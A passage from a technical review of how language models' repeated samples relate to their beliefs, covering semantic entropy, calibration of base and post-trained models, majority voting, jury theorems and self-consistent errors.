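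Qiu and colleagues did find gains in accuracy. In the best of four settings, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 improved from 24.9% to 35.6% on school mathematics problems after 40 rounds, without seeing the right answers. On separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Averaged over each run's best round, accuracy was 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different test conditions, so the procedure may mainly have brought out ability the model already had. In early trials, pushing harder for coherence also made some runs collapse onto a narrow set of answers, and the researchers had to draw half of the new answers from the original prompt to stabilize the runs.

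Qiu and colleagues argue that the search is unlikely to settle on a coherent conspiracy theory, because a false system of beliefs usually conflicts with much else in the pretraining data, which makes it improbable as a whole. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on texts that solved every mathematics problem twice, once correctly and once wrongly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the errors the generator could have made. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got 43.5–48.8% across four sizes of model, and slightly closer to 50% when the solutions were equally long. The models therefore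 roughly reproduced the proportions in the training texts when the two accounts were equally common and equally coherent. In a different experiment, a model of the largest of these sizes favored the correct answer over a single false rule, giving it 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

A search for coherent answers can also find something other than truth. *Internal coherence maximisation*, which is closely related to Qiu and colleagues' method, searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on poems, using an invented rule that the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining links the sun to quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised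 Elicitation* (2026) warns of a less artificial case, in which a data set has a feature more salient to the model than truth.

### Unequal authors

Betz and Richardson's simulated authors all wrote the same number of texts, so counting authors gives the same ratio as counting texts. Real authors differ in how much they write and how much they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied such differences with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world where the right answers were known.

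In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts. At temperature 1, a model trained on their texts was right about as often as a single expert, but with greedy decoding it was right more than 80% of the time. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. *Transcendence* (2024) therefore describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. If the experts share a misconception, the vote favours the error. The model could still learn the truth if experts wrote more about subjects they knew, because the right answer then appeared in more texts.

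Even with equal authors, the network may not hold the average as a single opinion. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on equations that each began with a label for the writer. Some writers nearly always used a symbol's true meaning, such as addition, and others a false one, such as subtraction. Just before the model answered, simple probes could recover both the true and the false result from its internal activity, whichever writer the label named. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both results and then picks the one that fits the writer. Betz and Richardson's belief test included no clue about who was writing, so their models may also have kept several authors' views separate and blended them only in the output.

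Betz and Richardson don't claim to have explained the contradictions of models trained on ordinary language. Their artificial language has no synonyms, hedges or complex sentences, their networks are tiny by current standards, and none of the models went through post-training. They mention a real model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. If a discursive dilemma caused this, most authors who compare Paris with Warsaw would have to put Paris further north, which is hard to believe. More likely, few texts compare the two cities at all. The simulated models differed most from their authors' votes on such rarely discussed pairs.

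## Measurements of meaning and confidence from repeated samples

In Betz and Richardson's artificial language, the probability of a single symbol gave the model's belief. Ordinary language has many ways to express the same answer, so anyone who measures a real model's answer distribution first has to decide which replies mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose the ten replies about the clockmakers are all worded differently. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten replies. It would be just as high if the replies named ten different cities.

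Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring the entropy of the meanings instead, and called it semantic entropy. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Sample several replies to the same prompt.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A language model trained to recognise entailment makes the comparison. It also receives the question, because "Geneva" on its own doesn't state anything.
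3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group.
4. Take the entropy of the groups' probabilities:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

If all ten replies count equally, the groups for Geneva, Lyon and Turin have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Ten replies that all named Geneva would have a semantic entropy of 0, however much their wording varied.

The discrete version of the method counts every reply equally, so it needs only the text of the replies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* for GPT-4, whose token probabilities weren't available at the time. Where probabilities are available, step 3 can use them, but a long reply is less probable than a short one because it has more tokens. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for length,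 though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the discrete version worked about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues did the last step differently, estimating the entropy by averaging −ln P(c) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.34 nats for the clockmakers. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, as in the formula above, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

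### Spread as a warning of error

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. The models gave ten sampled answers to each of about 8,000 trivia questions, answered from memory, and about 8,000 questions about a supplied passage. The largest model's answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings on the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on the passages. Just counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia that count provided most of the signal.

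The method worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. This complicates reading the samples as credences, because Keeling and Street recommended a temperature of 1 for that purpose. The best temperature for detecting mistakes may not be the one that best preserves the model's own distribution.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested six post-trained chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wording. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and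 a classifier trained on its internal activity gave 0.687.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can include different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

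Farquhar and colleagues limit their conclusions to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method doesn't detect misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward. If all ten replies named Lyon, the semantic entropy would be 0 whether or not Lyon was right.

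"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" suggests that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had implied. But semantic entropy measures how much meaning varies across a whole set of samples, not within any one conversation. Researchers train small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to predict from a model's internal activity during a single reply whether its semantic entropy would be high. These probes avoid the need for repeated sampling, and where they succeed, the model's internal state contains information about answers it didn't give.

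### How grouping changes the numbers

Semantic confidence, the share of replies in the largest group, depends on the grouping even more visibly than semantic entropy does. Here are four ways to group the same ten replies, assuming that two of them say "Geneva, Switzerland":

| Grouping | Group sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
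| By city | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| By city, with "Geneva, Switzerland" separate | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.4 |
| By river | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The last row groups Geneva with Lyon because both stand on the Rhône, while Turin is on the Po. This grouping would be wrong if the user wanted to know the city, but right if the user wanted to know the river. *Calibrated?* (2026), which applies semantic entropy to medical questions, calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" for this kind of reason. Two answers may recommend different drugs from the same class, and whether they agree depends on how specific the answer needs to be.

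The third row shows a more common failure. "Geneva, Switzerland" entails "Geneva", but a strict judge may deny that "Geneva" entails "Geneva, Switzerland". Farquhar and colleagues found a real case with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The algorithm put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

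Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that such comparisons, rather than the formula applied afterwards, limit these methods. They tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris. General-purpose tools for comparing sentences made the opposite error, rating two versions of an answer 0.91 similar when only the key fact had been changed.

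Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on sampled answers that another model had marked right or wrong. It learned to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. Substituting it into existing methods improved 120 of 126 results, and the best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. This supports their diagnosis, but the training pairs never included two wrong answers, so the replacement was not directly trained to recognise when a model repeats the same mistake. It might also have learned something about which answers look right, although the researchers tested it on question sets that they had not used for training.

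It is unclear how often grouping goes wrong in practice. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of the errors involved wordy refusals. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic methods agreed with a human rater on only about 80% of answer pairs. A user can avoid most of these errors by grouping ten replies by hand, but this is impractical for thousands of questions.

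Some variants avoid a sharp division into groups. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which links two replies strongly if each entails the other and weakly if only one entails the other. "Geneva" and "Geneva, Switzerland" would count as partly the same. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups replies by the distance between their numerical representations rather than by entailment. Hoche and colleagues' objection applies to this method if the representations reflect topic more than fact.

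Another criticism, from *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026), is that entropy treats every disagreement alike. A six-three-one split among three cities has an entropy of 0.90 whether the cities are neighbours or on different continents. Ignoring distance matters to someone booking a train, but less to someone asking what the model believes, since the congress met in only one city either way.

Small samples also bias the entropy estimate downwards. If the true probabilities are 60, 30 and 10%, ten draws will miss Turin 35% of the time, and the measured entropy then can't exceed 0.69. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that the usual estimates are too low for this reason, and that estimating how many meanings the sample missed can correct them.

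### Calibration as a by-product of training

A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats can show that one question is less settled than another, but it doesn't measure how likely Geneva is to be right. Semantic confidence at least has the form of a probability. Kuhn and colleagues thought calibration was a poor test for free-form answers because it would require the total probability of every way to state the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate such totals by counting samples.

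They represent the grouping as a function B, which takes a question x and a reply z and returns one answer from a list. The probability that the model gives answer k is the sum over all the strings that B assigns to k:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z\mid x)$$

Semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and calibration compares it with how often the most probable answer is right. Both depend on B, so a model could be calibrated about cities but miscalibrated about rivers.

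Their theory makes precise the easy improvement that a miscalibrated model has missed. If its top answers have a 70% share but are right only 60% of the time, the model could multiply the probability of every string that gives its top answer by 0.64 and rescale, which would lower the 70% to 60%. Training to predict text minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. The change would reduce the loss by

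$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. The adjustment may use a different factor for each level of confidence, and the proof holds for any choice of B.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture, with proofs of weaker versions. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement the network could easily learn. Whether this improvement is easy to learn depends on how the model writes, because the model can change an answer's probability only by changing the probabilities of single tokens. Suppose 40% of replies open with "Geneva" and 60% open with "The", and half of the second group go on to name Geneva, so 70% of all replies name it. To lower that to 60%, the model has to open with "Geneva" 34% of the time and name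 Geneva after "The" 39% of the time instead of 50%. Both changes require an estimate of how likely a reply with each opening is to name Geneva. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates at every token, the adjustment takes only a small extra computation.

A base model should therefore be calibrated on a type of question if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, even if it can't identify the right answer. It can plausibly do this for a question about the host of a congress. It is much less likely to manage it for a long algebra problem, where it usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

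### Which shares can be read as probabilities

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four question sets covered school mathematics, harder mathematics, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be difficult. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics, with written reasoning. The researchers drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1.

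| Model and style of answer | Finding | If the top answer has a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | nearly always well calibrated | it is right about 60% of the time |
| Base, with reasoning (mathematics) | underconfident | it is right more often than that |
| Post-trained, direct | often overconfident | it is often right less than 60% of the time |
| Post-trained, with reasoning (mathematics) | underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones | the error can go either way |

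The second row reflects the weak pluralities described earlier, which arise when many reasoning paths go wrong in different ways. The subject isn't the cause, because the same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

For base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on size or accuracy. A small model that gets most questions wrong can still be calibrated if its most common answer to each question makes up only a small share of the samples. Whether the model answered in a phrase or a sentence also made little difference, as we would expect if the calibration concerns meanings rather than particular strings.

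In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on and trained it to produce, straight from a school mathematics question, the answers that the model would have given in each of the three styles. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on could closely imitate its answer distribution, and poorly calibrated where the add-on failed, which was mainly for answers reached by reasoning. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment has only 15 data points from one family of models and one set of questions. Much of the pattern is also the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, which something else about reasoning could produce.

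Even in the favourable case, the result applies only to the most common answer. If a base model names Geneva in 60% of replies and Lyon in 30%, the theory supports reading 60% as the probability that Geneva is right, but it doesn't support reading 30% as the probability for Lyon. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect every answer to be calibrated at once, because that would require too many adjustments for a network to learn from its data.

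Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so the share for Geneva could be too high if questions about obscure congresses are harder than others with the same share. The theory extends to any subset that a model can easily recognise, but the tests covered only each of the four sets as a whole.

Finally, training rewards a model for matching text rather than facts. Matching text also means matching facts when the text that follows a question usually gives the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on questions chosen because many people have misconceptions about them.

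Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot the same question ten times is dealing with the cases in the lower half of the table. If six of the ten answers agree, that is evidence that the question is unsettled, but it doesn't mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right unless someone has tested that model's calibration on similar questions.

### Current reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are hard to compare with other models because they usually differ in other aspects of their training too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by studying two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters. Each version answered problems from five test sets eight times.

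Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to a problem coincide. If n replies are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the measure is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If the congress did meet in Geneva, three of the wrong replies are Lyon and one is Turin. Three of the six pairs of wrong replies match, so C is 0.5. On 500 competition mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised the average C from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger one. The average rose in all ten combinations of model size and test set.

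Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they failed on fewer and probably harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The figure still rose in all nine combinations that had enough problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but a rise in all nine is hard to attribute to chance. When a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree, so semantic entropy is less likely to reveal the error.

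Del and colleagues found a related weakness when they varied the number of samples from three open reasoning models. In mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 with two samples, compared with the 0.79 already mentioned for eight. In the humanities it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. For one model, with the total number of tokens held equal, agreement separated right from wrong answers less well when the reasoning was long than when it was short. A possible reason is that during long reasoning the model already tries and discards alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples. These results measure only how well agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones, so they don't show whether it is calibrated.

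Researchers have studied the calibration of commercial models less. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. These models date from 2025 and don't reason at length unless asked. On difficult four-option science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its calibration error was 0.41. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact version of the model, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version and again found an error of 0.41. A smaller exploratory check on Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, showed similar overconfidence.

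Ding found that part of this agreement followed an option's position in the list rather than the science, so a model that repeatedly chooses the third option may have little confidence in what that option states. Open-ended questions such as the one about the clockmakers avoid this problem, and the size of the error may not be the same for them.

Asking for written reasoning reduced calibration error in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 0.30 to 0.22. The model was overconfident without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 52% to 58% but left its average agreement almost unchanged at about 80%, so the gap between agreement and accuracy narrowed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning worsened calibration, but the base models they tested were well calibrated before they reasoned.

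Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured confidence from a single reasoning path, without repeated sampling, in five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The probability of the final answer was usually close to 1, even for wrong answers. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole reply gave a lower calibration error in every combination of model and problem set, because wrong reasoning tends to contain slightly less probable steps. Althoubi found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off and a sign of error with reasoning on.

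Base models are usually better calibrated than the models derived from them, so another approach is to use the base model to estimate confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to score the answers of the Qwen3 models derived from them. These scores did worse than agreement between samples in every case. The base model had learned to predict ordinary text, and the derived model's long reasoning may be too unlike that text for the base model's probabilities to be informative. Good calibration on a base model's own answers therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another model's answers.

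Developers can also try to adjust the distribution itself. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), tuning a single temperature makes semantic confidence better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. Because the temperature is chosen for these results, the adjusted shares are useful estimates of accuracy but not a more faithful record of what the network learned. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the training instead. It rewards replies according to both their correctness and their agreement with other samples, so that agreement comes to track accuracy. In a model trained this way, a 60% share for Geneva would be closer to a deliberate estimate than to a by-product of predicting text.

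## Tests of whether combining samples removes error

A vote among the ten replies about the clockmakers chooses Geneva. Whether voting makes a right answer more likely depends on why single replies go wrong. Voting can remove mistakes that differ from reply to reply, but it can't remove a mistake that all ten replies share.

### Why crowds can be right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent, meaning that each is right with the same probability, above one half, and that one voter's success makes no other voter's success more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as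 the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with 101 voters is right 2% of the time.

For numerical estimates, the usual argument is the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made popular. If the estimates are x₁ to x_N, their average is x̄ and the truth is θ, then

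$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Suppose 100 delegates attended the clockmakers' congress, and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors average 650 and the variance of their guesses is 625, so the average guess of 105 has a squared error of only 25. If they had guessed 130 and 140, the variance would be 25, and averaging would reduce the squared error only from 1,250 to 1,225.

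This theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it can't show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, relays this criticism and mentions forecasting data in which the collective error tended to be larger when the spread was larger. Adding someone who guesses wildly increases the spread, but it also increases the members' average error.

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied whether averaging one person's repeated estimates improves accuracy. It helps, but less than averaging estimates from different people. Herzog and Hertwig later found that it helps more if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats repeated samples from one language model as the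 machine equivalent of the crowd within.

### What a vote does to one model's samples

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting across reasoning paths in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). The method improved accuracy on reasoning problems. It works when wrong paths lead to different answers. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%, a vote among many samples is almost always right.

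A vote over enough samples returns the answer the model is most likely to give. If the model's belief is its most common answer, voting is a good way to find out what it believes, but that belief may be false. For example, a model asked where a congress met might answer Geneva 60% of the time and Lyon 30%. If the congress met in Lyon, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, and a vote among a hundred samples has almost none.

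The jury theorem can mislead here even though separate samples don't influence one another. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer in 80% of samples on half of them and in 40% on the other half, which are misleading. A majority vote among 101 samples will be right on nearly all of the first half and about 2% of the second, or 51% overall, which is worse than the 60% average for a single sample. Applying the theorem to that 60% average would wrongly predict that the vote is right 98% of the time.

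The samples in this example are independent on any one question, but the model isn't competent on every question. It is competent on average over the whole set, but its successes are then no longer independent, because one wrong sample makes it more likely that the question is misleading and that other samples are wrong too. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Their 2012 paper had proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

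Majority voting makes a right answer less likely on some real questions. Althoubi cites work by Bahuguna (2026) in which this happened on 57% of a set of difficult science problems for one small model and 66% for the other. The effect on total accuracy can be much smaller than these figures suggest, because the models were already unlikely to answer most of those problems correctly.

### Splitting the error into three parts

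A vote shows only whether an answer is right or wrong. Numerical estimates also show how far off an answer is and in which direction, so they allow a more detailed test. Fortuna and Bertalanič used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1 and an estimate a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They divide the error of sample k on question j into three parts:

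$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

- μ is the model's overall bias, its average error across all questions.
- c_j is the shared item error, the further error that all the model's samples have in common on question j.
- u_jk is the residual, which differs from sample to sample.

Suppose a model is asked how many watches Geneva exported in 1897. Its estimates are 0.2 too high on average across all questions but 1.2 too high on this one, so the shared item error is 1.0. Three samples have errors of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, so their residuals are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Averaging the samples removes the residuals but leaves an error of 1.2, as does taking the median. No rule whose result rises by one unit when every answer does can remove the 1.2 that the samples share.

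The share of the variation that samples have in common is

$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

where A is the variance of the shared item error across questions and B is the average variance of the residuals within a question. From ρ we can calculate how many independent answers N samples are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

If ρ were 0, thirty samples would count as thirty. If it were 1, they would count as one.

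Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated ρ from 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, given by 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median was 0.906, so thirty samples count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent samples. A million samples would still count as about 1.1, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of samples grows.

The samples in one team were nevertheless independent in the ordinary sense. After the researchers subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the correlation between two samples' residuals was between −0.01 and 0.03. ρ is high because the model's average error varies much more from question to question than its answers to a single question do. The value of ρ therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the model, and could be different for other questions.

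Combining thirty samples instead of using one reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If the samples had scattered evenly around the truth on every question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. These percentages measure the size of the error, capped at five orders of magnitude, whereas the figure of 1.1 independent answers is based on squared error. Averaging reduces the size of the error only when samples fall on both sides of the truth. For example, the three estimates of Geneva's watch exports are all too high, so the error of their average equals the average of their errors.

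All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the change at around two million, but this trend explained a median of only 17% of the variance in the shared item error. Errors in the answer key can't explain most of the rest, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged as possibly having a wrong key made little difference. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text, or something about the questions may lead models to make them.

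Making the samples more varied doesn't address this error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most. They also fitted a straight-line correction to questions with known answers and applied it to other questions. With the correction, the median gain from using a team of thirty rose from 1.5% to 4.3% of a single sample's error. The correction removed the overall bias but left the shared item error in place, because it adjusts an estimate of ten million watches by the same amount whether the estimate is high because the model made a mistake or because Geneva exported a lot of watches.

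Combining samples works better where the residual makes up more of the error. On a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, ρ was 0.76, and a team of thirty reduced one model's error by 21.7%, although the median gain was still only 2.1%. All the models tested had their reasoning modes turned off, and none was a leading commercial system, so the gain could differ with reasoning turned on or in leading systems.

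### Debate between copies of one model

Debate might remove more error than averaging, because a model that sees other answers could notice its own mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this by showing each member of a team the others' answers and asking it to revise, twice. In teams of five, the spread of the answers fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The variance of the shared item error changed by a median of less than 1%. The team's final answer had 2.1% less error than a single sample, but required fifteen answers instead of one.

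Even this small gain may not come from sharing answers. In a second set of runs, some samples were given only their own previous answer before revising. They improved at least as much as those given their teammates' answers, and the spread of their answers nearly doubled. A software fault gave some samples misread versions of their teammates' answers, but excluding the affected teams barely changed these results.

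Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement between fresh samples. If five fresh samples all give the answer Geneva, the model at least gives that answer reliably. If the answers agree only after the model has been shown the earlier replies, some of them may just repeat the majority answer.

### Why agreement can miss a mistake

We can see what agreement measures by subtracting the error of one sample from the error of another on the same question:

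$$e_{j1}-e_{j2} = u_{j1}-u_{j2}$$

The spread of the samples reflects only the residuals, because the overall bias and the shared item error cancel. It would be the same whether the estimates were right on average or all a thousand times too high. Semantic entropy has the same limitation.

Low agreement can still be a useful warning, because a model's answers often vary on questions it tends to get wrong. But there is no such warning when a model has learned something false and repeats it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these cases self-consistent errors. They took a model's greedy answer to a question, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a self-consistent error if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

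They tested four models on science and trivia questions, with separate test sets for the two kinds of error:

| Method | AUROC on errors that vary between samples | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A probe trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

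The poor result for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition. An answer that is the same in every sample has the lowest possible entropy, so a self-consistent error can never have higher entropy than a right answer. Some right answers vary between samples and so get a higher error score than these errors, which is how the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

The other two methods don't count samples, so the definition doesn't guarantee that they will do worse. Their decline suggests that a repeated error also looks more like knowledge inside the network. This is a problem for anyone looking there for the model's real belief, since the model may believe the false answer. The probe did improve when Tan and colleagues combined it with a probe of a second model's internal activity while that model processed the same answer. Together they had an AUROC of 0.81–0.93 on self-consistent errors.

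Using a larger model may not remove self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as size increased, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Repeated sampling therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

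### What reasoning does to a vote

Written reasoning has a similar effect. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning it on made a model's wrong answers match each other more often. This may be because reasoning corrects careless slips, which lead to many different answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Reasoning leaves fewer problems on which the vote is at risk of going wrong. This matters because we might otherwise expect voting to help less with reasoning on, since the right answer then has to compete with a more popular wrong one. Althoubi found that fewer than half of eight samples were right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons. When most of the samples were right, the vote almost never went wrong.

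These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall gain from voting. On competition mathematics, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for four other models. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they were already right about 95% of the time. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors expected from a single sample.

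There is weaker evidence that the vote does worse for reasoning models than for others on the difficult problems that remain. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The reasoning models had few such problems, and Althoubi does not treat the difference as established.

### Votes weighted by confidence

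If some samples are more reliable than others, a weighted vote could let the right answer win even when fewer samples give it. The usual method adds up the confidence of the samples behind each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. If the six Geneva replies each have a confidence of 0.5 and the three Lyon replies each have 0.9, Geneva still wins, by 3.0 to 2.7. Lyon would win only if the average confidence of its replies were more than twice that of Geneva's.

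Althoubi tested seven ways to weight votes on eight models and five sets of problems, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from sources such as token probabilities, the length of the reasoning and the model's assessment of its own answer. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about 14. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56% of cases.

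Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, report a gain after training a model to have more useful confidence. They stopped the model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer, to see how likely it was to be right from there. A probe estimated the same thing from the model's internal activity. Training then rewarded right answers and also rewarded a large gap between the probe's confidence at promising points and at unpromising ones. The table compares this training with two alternatives, using averages across several sets of problems:

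| What the training rewarded | One sample | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and a confidence gap | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Right answers only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Right answers and accurate stated confidence | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

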